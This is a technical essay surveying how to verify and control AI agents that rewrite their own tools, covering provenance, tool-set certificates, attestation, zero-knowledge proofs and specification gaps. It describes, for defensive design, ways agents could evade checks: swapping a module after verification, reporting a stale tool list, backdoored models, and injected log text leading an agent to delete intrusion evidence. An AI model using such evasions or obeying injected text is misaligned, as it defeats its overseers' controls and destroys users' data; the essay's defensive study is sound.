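On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, an open-source project that makes popular JavaScript libraries. All 84 versions had valid provenance. The attacker's code had run inside the project's genuine build process and used that process's identity to publish directly to npm, the main JavaScript package registry. TanStack's *Postmortem* reports that nobody stole npm credentials or compromised the publishing workflow itself. According to SLSA, the attestations correctly named the builder, repository and workflow, and users couldn't distinguish them from those on legitimate packages.

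InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) cites developers who pointed out that a compromised workflow can publish every package tied to its repository. TanStack also notes that nobody had to approve individual releases. Once the project had authorised the workflow, any code running in it could publish.

The malware ran as soon as someone installed an affected package. It stole credentials and tried to publish infected versions of other packages that the victim maintained. An agent that installed a package to inspect it would therefore have run the malware first.

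An outside researcher raised the alarm about 20 minutes after the releases, and TanStack had no alert of its own. TanStack considers itself lucky that the malware broke the project's tests, which made the attack easier to notice. The failed tests stopped the normal publishing step, but they couldn't protect the release because by then the malware was publishing the packages itself and didn't need the tests to pass.

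The attacker had also listed the author of the malicious change as "claude". TanStack says this identity was invented and has no connection to Anthropic's model. Anyone can enter any author name on an unsigned change, so the name isn't evidence that an AI system wrote it.

The security company StepSecurity said that the packages had valid Build Level 3 attestations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. SLSA's maintainers disagree, saying that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2 and that the isolation required at Level 3 would have prevented this attack. Their claim about isolation seems right, because the attacker's route depended on one build influencing another. But a Level 3 service would still issue valid provenance for malicious code in the source, and the maintainers acknowledge that isolation doesn't protect against malicious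 source code.

On their account, provenance can show that a particular builder made a package from a particular source. This stops an impostor who publishes a package under a familiar name but can't produce provenance from the real repository. But provenance can't show that the build ran the code the project meant to run. Even a rule that accepted only the expected builder would have let the TanStack packages through.

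The maintainers recommend additional evidence, such as signed records of how people reviewed the source. They also recommend independent rebuilding and alerts when a failed build publishes something. If TanStack's builds were reproducible, a clean rebuild would have produced different files from the malicious ones.

Similar cases have followed. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten malicious versions of another package in August, all with valid provenance. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reports another case in September.

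### Certificates tied to a set of tools

A build record covers one file, but an agent's powers depend on all its tools. In Zhou's example, an agent certified to generate code and run unit tests installs a web browser from a marketplace. Its certificate remains valid, although the agent can now do things that nobody considered when issuing it.

Zhou's remedy is to put a hash of the complete list of tools into the certificate. Each entry contains a tool's name, version, code hash and permissions. A fixed order and encoding ensure that the same list always gives the same hash:

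H = SHA-256(encode({(name₁, version₁, code hash₁, permissions₁), …}))

When the agent requests access to a service, a verifier recomputes H from the agent's current tools. If the result differs from the H in the certificate, the verifier refuses access until a person or organisation authorises the new tools. H doesn't include the agent's conversations or memories, so ordinary use doesn't affect the certificate.

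When an agent rewrites its log module, the module's code hash changes and so does H, whether the new version is faulty or repaired. The agent can't replace a tool unnoticed, but it also loses access after every harmless edit. If it revises its tools several times a day, someone will want to automate the renewals, and the certificate will then be only as reliable as the checks used for renewal.

For closed-source tools, Zhou's hash covers only the public description, so a provider could change the code behind it without changing H. The verifier also needs a truthful list, but an agent able to edit the code that compiles the list could keep sending the old one. Preventing this calls for something like hardware attestation. Approving each tool on the list also does not show that the tools are safe in combination.

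In *InterSAGE* (2026), a tool's provider signs a manifest naming the agent that may use the tool, so another agent can't copy the manifest and present it as its own. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) deals with tools that change after the model has read their descriptions. Suppose the log module's argument changes from days to hours. The call `delete_old_logs(30)` is still valid, but it now deletes logs older than 30 hours instead of 30 days. In the paper's design, the host keeps a signed credential for the version the model was shown and attaches it to the call, so the call can't silently run a different version.

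Zhou's tests mainly measure speed and whether the software follows its design. The checks add about 0.62 milliseconds to a tool call, mostly for writing a signed record, while a typical call takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. In a demonstration, the checks detected all five attacks Zhou tried, including an added tool, a tool with altered code and a forged certificate. Zhou says the automated tests, which covered nine structural attacks, check whether the algorithms are correct, not whether they resist real attackers. These successes are unsurprising because comparing hashes will always reveal altered code if the verifier has the right files. It would be more informative to measure how often ordinary updates interrupt an agent's work, and whether the people who renew certificates examine what changed.

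The certificate also names the agent's model, which is harder to verify because repeating a request may not reproduce the same text. Zhou ran nine models repeatedly with settings meant to minimise randomness. On average, two answers from the same model matched at 54 per cent of character positions, compared with 11 per cent for answers from different models. The same-model figure ranged from 17 to 99 per cent, depending on the model.

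In another test, Zhou trained hidden malicious behaviour into three small models, and repeating requests exposed the substitution about 99 per cent of the time. But the altered models' answers matched the originals in only about 6 per cent of positions, less than the average for unrelated models in the first test. The training had probably changed the models' general writing style, which would make the substitution easy to detect. An attacker who preserved the original model's style would be harder to catch.

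## Linking the checked file to the running program

A proof covers a program's text and a signature covers a file, but neither shows which code a running process contains. An agent could keep the approved log module in its tools folder, with a valid signature, while running the version that deletes 128 files. To prevent this, the harness has to load exactly the file that the checker accepted. Anyone who relies on the agent from another machine also needs evidence that the harness did so.

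### Checking one copy and loading another

Suppose the checker has accepted the repaired log module, whose hash is H. The loader, the part of the harness that turns files into running code, opens the file, computes its hash and confirms that it matches H. It then passes the file's name to the language runtime, which opens the file again and runs it. If the agent swaps in the faulty version between the two readings, that version runs even though the check succeeded. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. The interval may be under a millisecond, but if a program keeps swapping the two versions, a swap will eventually fall within it.

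To run the same bytes it checked, the loader should read the file only once. It copies the bytes into memory that the agent can't write to, then hashes that copy and runs it. The loader also has to control everything else that affects what runs. Python, for example, stores compiled versions of source files and by default reuses one if the date and size recorded in it match the source, so hashing the source alone isn't enough. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that a library loaded at run time can also change while the program's own file stays the same.

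The module must then stay unchanged while in use. The guidelines in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) prohibit an agent from modifying a loaded skill during a session. The runtime intercepts any attempt, refers it to a person, and records hashes of the content before and after, whatever the person decides. An agent that rewrites its log module would normally have to wait for the next session to use the new version.

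*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a check that runs just before the agent starts and compares the agent's model, its approved tools and a hash of its system prompt with values recorded at set-up. This catches a tool that someone has replaced since set-up. But the check runs within a single process and produces no signed report, so people on other machines would have to trust the operator's account of the result.

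### Remote attestation, step by step

Suppose a company runs its agent on a rented cloud machine. The cloud operator controls that machine, so an ordinary message from it is weak evidence about what it is running. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and can attest to the code loaded in it. It may hold one program or a whole virtual machine. Remote attestation then works as follows:

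1. As the harness loads into the TEE, the processor hashes its code and initial data. The result is the measurement, M.
2. The company's verifier sends the harness a fresh random number.
3. The harness passes the number to the hardware, which returns a signed report containing both the number and M. Certificates link the signing key to the processor's manufacturer.
4. The verifier checks the signature and certificates, confirms that the number is the one it sent, and compares M with the value it expects.

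Without the random number, the operator could save a good report, replace the harness and send the old report whenever someone asked. The number helps only if the verifier checks it. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a gap in how an open-source verifier handles this check.

The report also has to be tied to the connection, or the operator could forward the challenge to a genuine machine while the company sent its data to a different one. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a runtime for cloud agents. Omega's report includes a hash of a public key created inside the TEE. The user sets up an encrypted channel with that key, so only the attested system can read the messages.

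The verifier needs a reliable source for the expected value of M. If the harness is open source and its build is reproducible, anyone can compile it and compute M. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of TEE builds, notes that most end users lack the expertise to do this, but they can rely on others who have. For closed-source programs, users must accept the vendor's value. According to Imamura, a match then shows only that something with that hash is running.

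M describes what the TEE loaded, so it doesn't change if an attacker later exploits a fault in the harness. Some researchers have therefore tried to attest what programs do as they run. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents AEGIS, which attests whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from its authorised job.

### Modules loaded after the measurement

M also leaves out any module that the agent writes later. The harness could load the repaired log module, the faulty one or something else, and its report would contain the same M. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a similar system, in which the TEE measures a wrapper program containing a guardrail, and the wrapper then loads the developer's agent. The measurement therefore identifies the guardrail but not the agent. Zhou warns that an agent in a TEE is still a threat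 if it can acquire tools unnoticed.

The loader can make later modules visible by measuring each one before running it. It adds the module's hash to a special register that nobody can set to a chosen value:

new register value = hash(old register value, hash of the module)

The loader also keeps an ordinary list of the modules and their hashes. The hardware includes the register in its signed report, and the verifier recomputes the register's value from the list. If the agent loads the faulty log module, then loads the repaired one and deletes the faulty module's entry from the list, the recomputed value no longer matches the register. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture subsystem can already record files this way, and Intel's TDX, a TEE for virtual machines, provides suitable registers.

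This works only if the agent can't change the loader, since an altered loader could record H and run a different file. M therefore has to cover the loader, and the loader has to measure each module before running it.

Omega takes its measurements in layers. It measures the platform at start-up and the agent's code, model and policy when someone first uses the application, then reuses these values in later reports. Bodea and colleagues chose this design partly for speed, because a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent took about 18 seconds to start. If an agent rewrites its own tools, the stored values go out of date, so every new version would need a new measurement.

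An automated prover verified a model of Omega's attestation protocol. In the model, a user who accepts a report can be sure that the result came from a genuine Omega system. The proof assumes that the hardware's own attestation works. The tested prototype also lacked trusted boot and the hardware privilege levels meant to isolate agents from the rest of the system.

### Attesting the check itself

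A list of hashes is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the files do. Imamura therefore proposes running the checker in a TEE as well, so that the hardware signs a report linking a file's hash to the result of the check. For the log module, this could work as follows:

1. The operator publishes the specification and the source of a proof checker. Anyone can build the checker and compute its measurement, C.
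2. The agent submits the repaired module with a proof.
3. Inside a TEE, the checker hashes the module and checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the hardware signs a report containing C, H, the hash of the specification and the verdict.
4. The loader verifies the report, confirms that it contains the required checker and specification, and adds H to its list of approved hashes.
5. When the harness needs the module, the loader reads the file once, hashes its copy and runs that copy only if the hash is H.
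6. A user elsewhere sends a challenge and receives a fresh report with the harness's measurement, M.

M has to cover the loader's rules, including which checker and specification the loader requires. The user can then conclude that every module the harness loads has passed that check, without seeing the modules or knowing their hashes. The version that deletes 128 files fails at step 3 because it has no valid proof. If the agent replaces the repaired module with this version, it fails at step 5.

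If a build service compiles the module, the checker and the loader see different files. Imamura's full design adds a builder that also runs in a TEE, an idea from Hugenroth and colleagues. The verifier then compares three pieces of evidence:

```
build report:    source hash, build settings hash, compiled file hash
check report:    source hash, build settings hash, proof hash,
                 check settings, verdict
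running system:  loaded file hash
```

The hashes must match from step to step, as in an in-toto layout. The source and build settings must be the same in the first two reports, and the compiled file must be the one the system loaded.

The reports on builds and checks don't need a fresh random number, because whether a file passed a check doesn't change. But if the manufacturer revokes a vulnerable version of the TEE's firmware, reports from that version are no longer accepted, and someone has to repeat the builds and checks on an updated machine.

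Authors can run many checks and show only the favourable results, so the loader has to insist on a particular specification.

A signed verdict can also be wrong if the check behind it is flawed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a language model inspects private code inside a TEE and scores it. This could cover qualities that nobody has formalised, but signing the score doesn't make it correct.

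Imamura's prototype used Intel's SGX to run a syntax check and a security scanner on Python code, and produced a signed result. It did not include a proof checker, so the arrangement for the log module is still only a design.

### What each party still has to trust

The design removes the need to trust the agent, but a good deal remains in the trusted base:

- The user has to trust the specification, the checker, the loader, the language runtime and the functions that list and delete files. The user also depends on the processor's manufacturer and on whoever has physical access to the machines, but not on the cloud operator's software for keeping the harness intact.
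- The harness's operator has to trust the checker and the TEE it runs in, but not the author of the module or the proof.
- If the module is private, its author has to trust the checker and its TEE not to leak the code. The author can inspect the checker's source, and other people see only hashes, the check's settings and the verdict.

The proof's assumptions about the outside world remain too, including a correct clock, which the cloud operator may control.

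A TEE protects the harness from the host machine, but not from an agent running in the same TEE. Bodea and colleagues point out that all code in a confidential virtual machine normally runs at the same privilege level. The agent's modules therefore need their own sandbox, such as WebAssembly, or they might alter the loader.

Allen and colleagues note that the attestation protocol can't prevent a manufacturer from helping someone produce valid reports for a fake TEE. Physical attacks demonstrated in 2025 allowed people with access to a machine to forge reports from current TEEs, so Imamura wants a neutral party to house the checker.

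### Proofs in place of trusted hardware

Cryptography can provide similar evidence without a TEE. Suppose a program f turns an input u into an output y. Whoever ran f can use a succinct proof to convince others that y = f(u), and checking the proof is much faster than running f. A zero-knowledge proof can also keep part of the input secret.

Here f could be a proof checker. The agent would prove that it knows a module with hash H and a proof, accepted by the checker, that the module meets the published specification. Nobody else would need to see the module or rerun the check.

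Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes using such proofs for an agent's actions. Someone writes a policy as a logical formula, and a compiler translates it into polynomials. The system that would carry out the action accepts it only with a proof that it satisfies the policy. In Gabbay's translation, 0 means true and any positive number means false:

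- "a equals b" becomes (a − b)².
- "P and Q" becomes the sum of their values.
- "P or Q" becomes the product of their values.
- A range check gives 0 if a number is within its limits and 1 if it isn't.

Suppose that only users 1 and 2 may request deletions. Let u be the user, n the number of logs already deleted, b the size of the next batch and t the new total. The policy requires that u is 1 or 2, that t equals n + b, and that t is at most 100. It becomes

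(u − 1)²(u − 2)² + (t − n − b)² + r(t),

where r(t) is 0 if t is at most 100 and 1 otherwise.

| Proposed second batch | u | n | b | t | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired module | 2 | 64 | 36 | 100 | 0 |
| Faulty module | 2 | 64 | 64 | 128 | 1 |
| Faulty module with a false total | 2 | 64 | 64 | 100 | 784 |
| Repaired module, wrong user | 3 | 64 | 36 | 100 | 4 |

No term can be negative, so one violation can't cancel another, and the total is 0 only if the action meets every condition. A compiler can build the range check from polynomials, although the check isn't a polynomial as written. For example, it can require seven digits that represent 100 − t in binary, where each digit d satisfies d(d − 1) = 0 and is therefore 0 or 1. Seven binary digits can represent only 0 to 127, so no such digits exist for t = 128, where 100 − t is −28.

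For a calculation with several steps, the prover supplies a table with one column per step. Gabbay's example is a proof that 2² = 4, using the rules that a⁰ = 1 and that each higher power is a times the one before:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Result | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Earlier column used | 1 (ignored) | 1 | 2 |

Every column must either contain a⁰ = 1 or follow from the column it refers to. A table with only the last column fails because the column it refers to is missing, even though 2² = 4 is correct. A table for the log module could have one column per batch, with n equal to the total from the previous batch.

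A proof system keeps the proof short by turning each row into a polynomial. For example, the results 1, 2 and 4 are the values of (X² − X + 2)/2 at X = 1, 2 and 3. A false claim then amounts to asserting that two different polynomials are equal. Two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree at no more than d points, so a verifier that picks one of q points at random misses the difference with probability at most d/q. For a degree of one million and 2¹²⁸ points, this bound is about 3 × 10⁻³³. The prover must commit to the polynomials before learning which point the verifier will test.

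Gabbay acknowledges that a certificate doesn't show that the policy was well chosen or that the compiler has no bugs. The numbers also need a reliable source. If the agent can claim that n is 0 before its second batch, the faulty batch gives t = 64 and passes. The receiving system should therefore keep the count itself, but then it could add 64 and 64 and refuse the request without a proof. A cryptographic proof is more useful when the check takes a lot of computation or depends on private data.

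### Proving costs and the program actually running

Gabbay gives no figures for proving overhead and leaves benchmarks to future work. Most published figures are for neural networks. Allen and colleagues cite an older benchmark in which proving one calculation by a network of about 18 million parameters took around a minute on a powerful cloud machine. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) reports that zkAgent, a system for proving which model produced an output, needs minutes per query. By contrast, Allen and colleagues report that running a language model of 8 billion parameters in a TEE adds less than 7 per cent overhead to inference.

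Checking a finished proof is much faster than producing one. Zhou's agent certificates take 97 microseconds to verify with ordinary signatures and hashes, and 13.8 milliseconds in a version that uses zero-knowledge proofs.

The added computation might be acceptable for a load-time check, because the agent needs only one proof for each new version of a module. Necula and Lee's proof checker took a few milliseconds on a 1990s processor, so it needs far less computation than a language model. But neither Gabbay nor Imamura measures how much computation it takes to run a proof checker inside a zero-knowledge proof, and Imamura considers software builds and long test campaigns too heavy for this method.

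Allen and colleagues also point out that a zero-knowledge proof about some code doesn't show that the agent a user is dealing with runs that code. An agent could present a valid proof about the repaired log module while running the faulty one. A TEE can identify the running code, but its report alone doesn't show what private code does. The two methods can be combined if both refer to the same hash H, but the user then depends on trusted hardware again. Gabbay's certificates avoid this problem because the receiving system checks every action, whichever program proposed it.

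| Method | What it establishes | Cost | What remains trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loader checks the proof itself | The file it is about to load meets the specification | One proof check; milliseconds for short programs | Specification, checker, loader and machine |
| Remote attestation alone | Which code the TEE loaded | Low while running; about 18 seconds to start a virtual machine in Bodea and colleagues' test | TEE, manufacturer, physical security and source of the expected hash |
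| Attested verification | The loaded file passed a named check | One check in a TEE, plus attestation of the harness | As above, plus specification, checker, loader and any builder |
| Zero-knowledge proof about code | Code with a given hash has a property | High for large computations; milliseconds to verify in Zhou's system | Specification, proof system and translation into polynomials; the link to the running program needs separate evidence |
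| Gabbay's action certificate | One proposed action satisfies a policy | Not yet measured | Policy, compiler, proof system and source of the input data |

If the user controls the machine and can see the module, the loader can check the proof itself, and a TEE or a zero-knowledge proof adds little. Attested verification makes more sense when the agent runs on someone else's machine or the module's author wants to keep the code private. Zero-knowledge proofs are an alternative for people who won't rely on a hardware manufacturer, but for now they work best for small computations.

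## Why a verified module can still cause harm

A verified log module may still delete something people need, even if the checker has no faults, the module meets its specification, and the loader runs exactly the file that the checker accepted. The specification may be wrong, code outside the proof may fail, or the machine may violate the proof's assumptions. No proof about the module covers when the model calls it or what the model combines it with.

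### Mistakes in the specification

The security software in Philipp's project passed every proof obligation, but testing still found defects in it. One was in the code for SSH. Both ends of an SSH connection compute their encryption keys by hashing several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them:

```
standard:      hash(K, H, X, session identifier)
agent's code:  hash(K, X, H, session identifier)
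```

The program combined values in the wrong order when it computed its keys. The values included a shared secret, a hash of the opening exchange, and a letter that identifies the key. Nobody had specified their order, so no proof obligation covered it. The opening handshake appeared to work because it uses the hash but none of these keys. The fault appeared when the program connected to OpenSSH, a widely used SSH implementation, and the first encrypted packet didn't decrypt correctly. Two copies of the faulty program would have communicated without trouble, since both would have computed the same wrong keys.

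Another defect was in the agent's encoder for FrodoKEM, which packs a message into a grid of numbers. The encoder always put two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of FrodoKEM. It passed all its proofs and the official test examples for that version, but failed the test examples for the larger versions.

Philipp recommends combining proofs with official test examples, tests against independent software, and human review of the specification. The tests need to be independent because an agent that writes both the code and its tests can make the same mistake in both. He also suggests that standards bodies publish specifications that a verifier can read. With such specifications, both defects would have made proofs fail. The log module has no published standard or independent implementation, so the nearest substitute may be to list every file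 in a real directory that the specification would allow the module to delete, and show the list to the people who use the logs.

A specification can also be wrong when the code is right. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* describes such a case in a library for ML-KEM, the other key method that Philipp's agents implemented. One step takes a number y, stored in d bits, and rounds 3,329 × y ÷ 2ᵈ to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor before dividing, so the specification should have added 2ᵈ⁻¹, but it added 1,664, the correct constant for a neighbouring function that divides by 3,329. For d = 1 and y = 0, the specification gave 832, when the correct result is 0.

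The library's code used the correct constant, but its specification did not. Checking the relevant proofs would have exposed the mismatch, but the build accepted them without checking. Symbolic Software is in an open dispute with Cryspen, the company that wrote the library, but anyone can check the arithmetic. An agent told to make the proof pass could have changed the correct code to match the wrong specification.

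Deliberately breaking verified code and checking whether it still passes verification can reveal gaps in the specification. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) call this negative testing in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They studied three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, that keep copies of the same data on several machines. IronFleet contained code to ignore repeated requests. The researchers disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification didn't require repeated requests to be ignored. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that the property, as they understood it, didn't include this requirement.

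Someone could remove the log module's limit of 100 and run the verifier again. If the module still passes, the specification no longer contains its second clause. An agent could try hundreds of such changes with little effort. But this negative testing finds only requirements that the code already meets, so it can't reveal a requirement that both the code and the specification lack.

### Code outside the proof

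Faults tend to turn up in the parts of a program that its proof doesn't cover. lean-zip is a file compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test in which a Claude agent searched a copy of lean-zip for faults. The theorems and documentation were removed from the copy first, in case the agent gave up when it learned that the code was verified.

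The agent used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs. After about 19 hours and 105 million executions, it had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It had found two faults elsewhere:

- The part of lean-zip that reads archive files had no theorems. It trusted the size stated in a file's header, so a 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program compares the stated size with the real file first.
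- Lean's runtime reserves 24 + n bytes for an array of n bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then allows a read of up to n bytes into them. This fault affected every version of Lean 4 at the time.

No theorem about lean-zip could have ruled out the second fault, because every such theorem assumes the runtime is correct. The clean result for lean-zip's own code is evidence for the language as much as for the proofs, since Lean prevents most memory errors in any program, even without proofs. The compression theorem, taken alone, would also hold for a program that copied its input without compressing it.

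*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes an earlier example of the same pattern. The study compiled randomly generated programs with several compilers and compared their output. It reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including CompCert, whose optimisation steps have machine-checked proofs. Six of CompCert's bugs silently produced wrong code, and all six were in the part that had no proof at the time.

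Yang and colleagues also found that CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted a 16-bit limit on a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction that doesn't exist. The next program in the build process rejected it, so no faulty program resulted. They found none of the bugs in CompCert's proved optimisation steps that they had found in every other compiler they tested. After about six years of processor time, they had found no wrong code from the latest development version.

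Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months studying three verified systems and found 16 bugs. None was in the verified protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right. Eleven were in the layer, typically only a few hundred lines long, that connects the verified code to the network and disk. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools.

When every module in a harness uses the same few functions to list and delete files, reviewers and testers can concentrate on that small amount of code, and one thorough test of it benefits every module the agent writes. That advantage disappears if each module brings its own connecting code.

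### Assumptions about the environment

Most of the faults in that connecting layer came from wrong assumptions about the network, the disk or the machine's limits. Verdi's server crashed when a client's request arrived in pieces, because its code relied on one read returning the whole request. Chapar used a network protocol that may lose or repeat packets, but the algorithm it implemented required a reliable network. An old update that arrived twice could therefore overwrite a newer one.

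Verdi also treated any failure to open its saved data as a sign that none existed, so a brief memory shortage during a restart could make it continue as if earlier operations had never happened. In another case, a function generated from verified code ran out of stack memory when one machine fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof covered the function's results but not its memory use.

Hardware can break assumptions too. Repeatedly accessing one row of some memory chips can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. A single flipped bit could change the log module's limit from 100 to 228. Philipp's proofs also assume a correct compiler, and his tests for timing leaks might miss one that depends on a particular processor.

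Some assumptions are true when the harness loads a module and become false later. Suppose that three months after the check, someone installs a database that keeps a file called `orders.log` in `/agent/logs`. This file holds orders that the database has not yet copied into its main storage. If no order arrives for 30 days, the log module deletes the file and the orders in it. The module hasn't changed, so its hash still matches, its proof is still valid, and remote attestation still reports approved code.

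The best remedy is to write down each assumption and have the harness check it whenever possible. Before a clean-up, for example, the harness could compare the clock with a time server and confirm that a registered logging program created every file in the directory. Fonseca and colleagues also built tests that subject the connecting layer to awkward but permitted conditions, such as repeated packets, half-finished disk writes and spurious errors. Their full toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs. But a harness can't check an assumption nobody has noticed, and people often notice one only when it fails.

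### Safe parts in unsafe combinations

The log module deletes at most 100 files per call, so 50 calls can delete 5,000. The proof holds for every call, but a user who wants to lose no more than 100 files a day needs a daily limit. The harness can enforce one by keeping a running total where the agent can't edit it. It has to add each batch to the total before the deletion starts. Otherwise, two calls running at once could both read a total of 60 and each delete another 40 files, bringing the day's deletions to 140.

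Eisenach and colleagues prove that in L3M, the child agents an agent starts can't together spend more than that agent's budget, however many there are. The theorem covers a single round in which parents lend budget to their children. Later loans and repayments would need a further proof.

A crash can also turn one permitted call into two. Eisenach and colleagues note that carrying out an action and recording its result are separate steps. If the machine fails between them, the harness may repeat a call that has already deleted 100 files. If each request has its own number, the receiving function can ignore repeats. Code outside IronFleet's specification did something similar.

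Some limits on individual tools still hold when the tools are combined. If no tool can delete anything outside `LOG_DIR`, and no tool can loosen another's limits, then no sequence of calls can delete anything outside it. The combination may still do harm. Suppose a second tool reorganises the user's files, and the model has it move `/home/user/thesis.txt` to `/agent/logs/thesis.log`. The move destroys nothing, so the tool meets its specification. Because the file keeps its old date, the log module deletes it at the next clean-up, as its verified specification allows.

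Tools can leak data in a similar way. One tool reads logs and has no network access, while another sends status messages and can't read files. Neither can leak a password from a log, but the model can copy text from one to the other. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, represents such cases with rules that take effect only when several capabilities are present together. Let r be the ability to read logs, s the ability to send messages and f the forbidden result, with the rule {r, s} → {f}. The closure cl(A) of a set of capabilities A is everything obtainable by applying the rules until nothing new appears:

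- cl({r}) = {r}
- cl({s}) = {s}
- cl({r, s}) = {r, s, f}

The first two sets are safe, but their union isn't. A harness can compute a closure quickly, so it could run this test whenever an agent acquires a tool. The test works only if someone has already written the rule, however, and the dangerous combinations that matter most may be ones nobody has listed. In a sample of 900 task records from public benchmarks, Spera found that 42.6 per cent contained steps that needed several capabilities at once. That figure doesn't measure how many of these dependencies are dangerous. Spera notes that a provisional patent covers the method and acknowledges that security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades.

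The same problem arises between agents and between services. Bhardwaj cites work on OMNI-LEAK, in which data passed between agents that looked well isolated. *AgentRFC* (2026) describes a chain in which an agent trusts one server, which forwards requests to a second. Malicious text from the second server then reaches the agent as if the trusted server had produced it.

A harness can prevent some leaks by separating the ability to read private data from the ability to send data out. In L3M, a container step that can see private source code has no network access, and neither does any later step in the same plan. This doesn't help when an agent's grant lets it both read a secret and publish files. Agent libOS uses labels on data, which are more flexible. But once a model has read a private log, the harness must treat everything the model writes afterwards as potentially private, which blocks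 many harmless messages.

### When guarantees do combine

Engineers can combine proofs about separate parts if each proof states what it assumes about the others. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, and Cliff Jones published a version for concurrent programs in 1983. In its simplest form, the rule for two components M₁ and M₂ is:

- M₁ guarantees P as long as A holds.
- M₂ guarantees A.
- Therefore M₁ and M₂ running together guarantee P.

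Let M₁ be the log module and P the requirement that it never deletes a recently changed file. Another program could break P by writing to an old log just after M₁ has read its date. So let A be the assumption that no program changes a log once it has gone a full day without a change. Suppose M₂ is a logging program that starts a new file at midnight and never writes to earlier ones. M₂ guarantees A, and M₁ and M₂ together guarantee P, which can be shown without analysing every order in which their steps might occur.

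M₂ has to include everything that could violate the assumption A. If a person can open an old log in a text editor, the argument fails unless the system prevents this or adds a guarantee that covers it. The guarantee must also be at least as strong as the assumption. For example, a logging program that kept the same file open for a week could leave it unchanged for two days and then write to it again.

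A circular argument, in which two components each rely on the other's guarantee, can establish a safety property if each component keeps its guarantee for at least one step longer than the other has kept its own. Neither can then be the first to break its guarantee. The same reasoning fails for liveness properties. Suppose an archiver will copy the logs once the log module has freed some space, and the log module will delete logs once the archiver has copied them. If the disk is full, both wait forever, even though each meets its specification.

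This method suits an agent that replaces its modules one at a time. If the new version guarantees everything the old one did and assumes nothing more, the proofs about the other modules remain valid. Otherwise the harness has to recheck every module that relied on the lost guarantee, so it needs a record of which module relies on which.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes two systems that use separate specifications for areas such as memory, tool calls and human approval, then combine them. The separation lets specialists review their own areas. The survey finds that most work covers the order of actions and the safety of tool calls, and that much less covers credentials and collusion between agents.

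Confidentiality is even harder to preserve when systems are combined. In the late 1980s, Daryl McCullough showed that two systems can each satisfy a common definition of noninterference but fail to satisfy it once connected. Verifying information flow in a combined system therefore requires either a definition that still holds when systems are connected or a new proof for the whole system.

### Decisions left to the model

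Suppose a user asks the agent to clear logs older than a month, and the model calls `delete_old_logs(1)`. The module handles that argument correctly and deletes up to 100 logs, some of them only days old. An attacker who has broken into the machine could cause the same call by writing in a log that the disk is full and only today's logs matter. An agent that reads this may then delete the evidence of the break-in. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf.

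If a module takes a customer's number as an argument, a proof can establish that it deletes only that customer's records, but not that the model chose the right customer. Rules about tool calls don't necessarily catch this mistake. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* notes that the usual rules constrain what an agent does and when, but not whether an identifier it supplies is genuine.

Restricting an agent to approved tools offers less protection than it appears to if one of those tools can run programs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) constructs an agent that requests only approved tools, including an interpreter. It proves that no algorithm can determine, for every input, whether this agent will have the interpreter run a given dangerous program. The interpreter itself may be correct, because the danger is in the text the agent gives it. The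 paper adds that a person can take the interpreter's place. For example, a tool that only displays messages can display one that persuades an administrator to delete the logs.

The most reliable remedy is to take the decision away from the model where possible. If company policy is to keep logs for 30 days, the module can reject any shorter period, and the verifier can prove that it does. The harness can also grant access for one task and withdraw it afterwards. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) recommends this approach, partly because a series of individually authorised steps can produce an outcome that nobody approved.

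The model has to make some decisions, or the agent would be of little use. The harness can ask a person about unusual calls, but the person needs to know what each call will do. "Delete 100 files, including logs from last week" is more useful than `delete_old_logs(1)`.

### What the proofs still achieve

Two claims by defenders of verification still hold in many of these cases. Philipp argues that a proof removes an entire class of defects, whoever wrote the code. Eisenach and colleagues argue that a malicious instruction can change which actions a model attempts but not which ones it is allowed to take, so the damage stays within known bounds.

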